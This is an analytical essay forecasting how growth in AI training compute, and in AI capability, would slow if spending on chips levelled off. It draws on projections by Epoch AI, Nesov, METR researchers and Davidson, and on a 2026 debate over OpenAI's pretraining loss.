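Training compute could easily grow more slowly than this once budgets are flat. At the longer-run rate of about 1.4 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years, and even at that rate, much of the growth came from one-time gains.

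### Why growth would slow gradually

A company that freezes its budget keeps the chips it has already bought, and after years of fast growth most of them are new. Suppose its yearly purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5 times a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold. Spending then freezes, price-performance keeps growing 1.45 times a year, and chips last five years. Counting the last purchase before the freeze as 1,

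stock at the freeze = 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026 ≈ 1.65

stock a year later = 1.45 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 ≈ 3.07

growth in the first year = 3.07 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.86

The oldest chips, which drop out, are a tiny part of the total, while the new purchase is nearly as large as the whole previous stock. Growth reaches the price-performance rate only in the fifth year, when the company has replaced every chip from before the freeze:

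| Year after the change | Spending stays flat | Spending halves once, then stays flat | Spending falls 31% every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86× | 1.42× | 1.59× |
| 2 | 1.66× | 1.42× | 1.36× |
| 3 | 1.57× | 1.41× | 1.24× |
| 4 | 1.50× | 1.39× | 1.14× |
| 5 | 1.45× | 1.34× | 1.00× |
| All five years | 10.6× | 5.3× | 3.0× |

If spending stays flat, the stock of computing power grows more than tenfold in five years, compared with 6.4-fold at the price-performance rate alone. Epoch AI likewise says that the stock can keep growing for years when capital expenditure is level. Growth eventually slows to the price-performance rate, and how soon depends on how long chips last. If they wore out after three years, growth would slow to that rate, 1.45 times a year, by the third year.

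The model leaves out the cost of running the chips. Although the company spends the same on hardware every year, the value of the hardware it operates more than doubles before levelling off, so it needs roughly twice as much space and electricity. If the spending freeze also covered these costs, growth would slow sooner.

Growth in training compute would also slow sooner for developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because a fixed rental budget buys more compute only when rental prices fall. Rental prices probably would fall, since cloud companies would be adding capacity faster than their customers' budgets were growing.

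### Flat spending and falling spending

The stock of computing power can keep growing after a large fall in spending. If spending halves once and then stays level, the stock still grows by about 40% a year for four years, and after five years it is half as large as it would have been with flat spending. Spending would have to fall by more than 98% for the stock to shrink in the first year, because so few chips are due for retirement. These figures would not hold in a crash so deep that owners switched off working chips to save electricity.

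A long decline in spending reduces growth more than a single cut does. In the last column, spending each year is about 0.69 times the previous year's (1 ÷ 1.45), which just cancels the improvement in price-performance. The company therefore buys the same amount of computing every year, and growth stops in the fifth year.

### How much one training run can use

The largest training run uses only some of a developer's chips for part of the year, so its compute can grow faster than the developer's stock of chips until the run uses all of them for the whole year.

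Running time has a limit because chips and methods keep improving. Suppose a company wants to finish a model by a certain date. An earlier start gives it more time, but commits it to older hardware and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L is worth L × e^(−rL), which is highest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI uses growth of 3 times a year for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware:

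longest useful run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5, even if budgets kept rising as before. Slower progress would raise the limit. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the same formula would give 12 months, so a spending plateau that held back research would make it worthwhile to train for about 1.4 times as long.

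Developers have more room to increase training compute by giving a larger share of their chips to one run. If Colossus 2 spent nine months training a single model at 40% utilisation, it would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Growth of that size would take about two years at 5 times per year, and more than eight years at 1.49 times per year. Epoch AI likewise expected in a 2025 essay that leading developers could keep training compute growing 5 times per year for another one to two years by giving a larger fraction of their chips to training, even if their total computing power grew more slowly.

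A developer can use this reserve only once. Training across several sites would raise the limit on a run from one campus to everything the developer owns or rents, but it would not add any computing power. Once a run used most of the fleet, it could grow only as fast as the fleet did.

### Longer lead times

Growth may also slow before budgets stop rising, because larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

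| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30m | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30m–1bn | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3bn | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30bn | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30bn | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300bn | 4–5 years |

Investors would rather expand in stages than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. It estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

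A delay of one year per tenfold rise seems too small to cost five years, since the distance from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.82 tenfold rises. But the delay applies to every stage. The dates fit a rule in which a 2.2-fold expansion takes one year at the starting level, two years at $150 billion and nearly three at $1 trillion:

without delays = 1.82 ÷ log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

with delays = (1.82 + 1.82² ÷ 2) ÷ log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 10.2 years

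Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each tenfold rise adds a delay of only four months, which would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2032.

So far there has been little sign of the slowdown. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. But there are hints of slower growth ahead. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the two previous years, and the company expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, as Epoch AI assumes, growth would be 2.5-fold a year.

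Lead times matter much less once spending is flat, because a constant budget needs no new chip factories. They would even make compute growth slow more gradually at the start of a plateau, since companies would finish the sites they had begun. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, almost 2.5 times Colossus 2's current capacity.

### Published projections

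In May 2025 Epoch AI published three scenarios for the cost of the largest training cluster. In the median scenario, the cost keeps growing about threefold a year, as it has in the past, and reaches $200 billion in 2030. Shortages of power and chips then hold growth to 20% a year. In the conservative scenario, the cost levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue and pay for a $1 trillion cluster by 2030, and spending then grows 30% a year. Epoch AI lowered its initial median and aggressive figures after adding up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need.

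Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, projects a sharper slowdown. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a system that ran at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Nesov expected the company's site in Abilene, Texas, to be about 160 times as fast in 2026, which is 3.55-fold growth a year. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once funding stops rising, speed would grow only 1.4-fold a year. Systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

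The projections are easier to compare if they all use the same growth in price-performance, 1.4 times a year, and constant run lengths:

| Projection | Cost of the largest cluster at the slowdown | Growth in spending afterwards | Growth in compute afterwards | Years per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, conservative | $30bn | None | 1.40× | 6.8 |
| Nesov | $140bn | None | 1.40× | 6.8 |
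| Epoch AI, median | $200bn | 20% a year | 1.68× | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | $1,000bn | 30% a year | 1.82× | 3.8 |

Nesov and Epoch AI's median scenario nearly agree on how large clusters will get before growth slows, but they differ on whether spending then stops rising or rises slowly. Over a long period, this difference matters more than the size clusters reach before the slowdown. Spending growth of 20% a year would seem very slow to the companies now buying chips, but it cuts the time for a 2,000-fold increase in compute from about 22 years to under 15.

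Spending in 2026 is ahead of Nesov's path, because the Memphis campus cost about twice what Nesov expected for Abilene. But Nesov's 2028 system would need about four times the capacity that Hyperion is planned to have at the start of 2028. To stay on the path until then, a company would have to finish a site much larger than any in Epoch AI's data, or train across several sites.

A reader of Nesov's post proposed projecting compute from the supply of chips instead of from spending. Compute would then depend on the area of silicon that factories produce, the speed per unit of area, and the share of chips used in one training run. The reader expected silicon production to grow 1.3-fold a year after the slowdown and speed per area 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold. Nesov replied that chips are becoming more complicated to make, so the cost of a given area probably won't fall. If so,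 buying 1.3 times as much silicon each year means spending 1.3 times as much. On a flat budget, compute would grow only 1.2-fold a year and take more than 12 years to rise tenfold.

Nesov estimated that removing Nvidia's margin entirely would lower the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which would save less than three of the 22 years.

### What slower compute would mean for capability

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use projected compute to forecast what AI can do. They measure capability by the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

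Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much further better methods make each operation go. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

When β is positive, each further percentage gain takes more experiments than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. In the long run, this leads to

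growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly. Training and experiments depend on the same computing budget, so growth in capability, measured by time horizon, is proportional to growth in compute when both are on a logarithmic scale.

One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. The delay is greater for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

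OpenAI still forecasts that spending will rise. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so with a flat budget the time horizon would double about as often as price-performance does. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, the time horizon would double every 21 months instead of every seven.

The model fits some data well. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain AI models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Within both families, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. But these data test only the link between training compute and capability when algorithms are fixed. They provide no evidence that algorithmic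 progress depends on compute, which is the part of the model responsible for much of the predicted slowdown.

The assumption of steady progress has also become doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast in 2024, so capability growth can speed up without a matching change in compute growth. Reasoning may have been a one-time gain, in which case capability could return to its old proportion to compute growth, but from a higher level.

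Slower growth in compute would probably take a while to noticeably slow AI progress. Another reader of Nesov's post expected that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use the hardware they have. The same reader guessed that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Whitfill and colleagues ignore most of this delay.

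Nesov also argues that training text is running out. Efficient designs that use only a small part of the model for each token need more training data. Nesov estimates that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest datasets that developers had disclosed in 2025 held about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the data about five times with little drawback, but further repetition helps less. A tenfold rise in compute after 2030 might therefore improve models less than one does today, unless developers find other material to train on.

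### Whether better algorithms can make up the difference

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3 to 4 times a year. Multiplying this by growth in raw compute gives growth in effective compute, which is the raw compute that older methods would need for the same result. At 3 times a year, the possible outcomes are far apart:

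| | Raw compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Time per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets keep rising | 5× | 3× | 15× | 10 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms unaffected | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 months |
| Flat budgets, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.49× | 1.3× | 2.0× | 3.4 years |

Flat budgets cut growth in effective compute by a little under half on a logarithmic scale if algorithmic progress is unaffected. The cut is three-quarters if algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth does, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about tenfold a year to offset flat budgets entirely.

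Researchers measured these rates while compute was growing fast, so the measurements can't show which outcome will occur. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) expect limits on compute to slow growth in the time horizon somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of that slowdown.

Algorithms might depend on compute partly because some methods work well only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The design might save only 10% over older ones in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but be four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that discovered it but kept its runs small would miss most of the gain.

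Davidson argues that the effect is small from one year to the next. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. If the company had used the new methods at its 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold improvement. The difference is modest over one year but would compound to a factor of about four over five years of flat budgets, so it matters more for a long plateau than for the rapid acceleration Davidson has in mind.

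The other reason is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If chips are the bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, extra researchers contribute little, whether people or AI systems. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points to evidence against the strictest form of this view. AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute, though Davidson adds that one could still come later. So far, AI has been speeding up research at companies whose supply of chips was also growing several-fold a year. With flat budgets, that supply would no longer grow as fast.

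### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that bear on this dispute, the pretraining loss of its models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, reports that across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

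Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold rise in compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one, so steady growth in compute should have produced a gradual slowdown. If OpenAI's compute was growing no faster than before, better algorithms must have caused most of the acceleration, and compute would matter less than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

A more ordinary explanation, given in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its supply of chips grew. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the accumulated improvements and compute in quick succession. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another very large training run.

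The earlier data fit this account. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The slow trend before 2026 was therefore mostly a long pause after an early drop, and including the pause in the average makes the later rate look more extraordinary. If gw is right, a developer with a flat budget could not repeat the jump, because it would have no large surplus of unused chips.

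The break may also be partly an artefact. According to the same blog, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the comparison. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output, which pretraining loss does not measure.

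Loss also doesn't measure gains from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. According to Lorica, Anthropic's concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. A limit set by budgets could have the same effect, since a developer that could not afford a larger pretraining run would have every reason to look for gains elsewhere in training.

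Davidson asks AI companies to train a model with the newest methods but only the previous year's compute, and to publish how it performs. The results would show how much progress remains when training compute stops growing. Loss curves alone can't show this because they don't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute.
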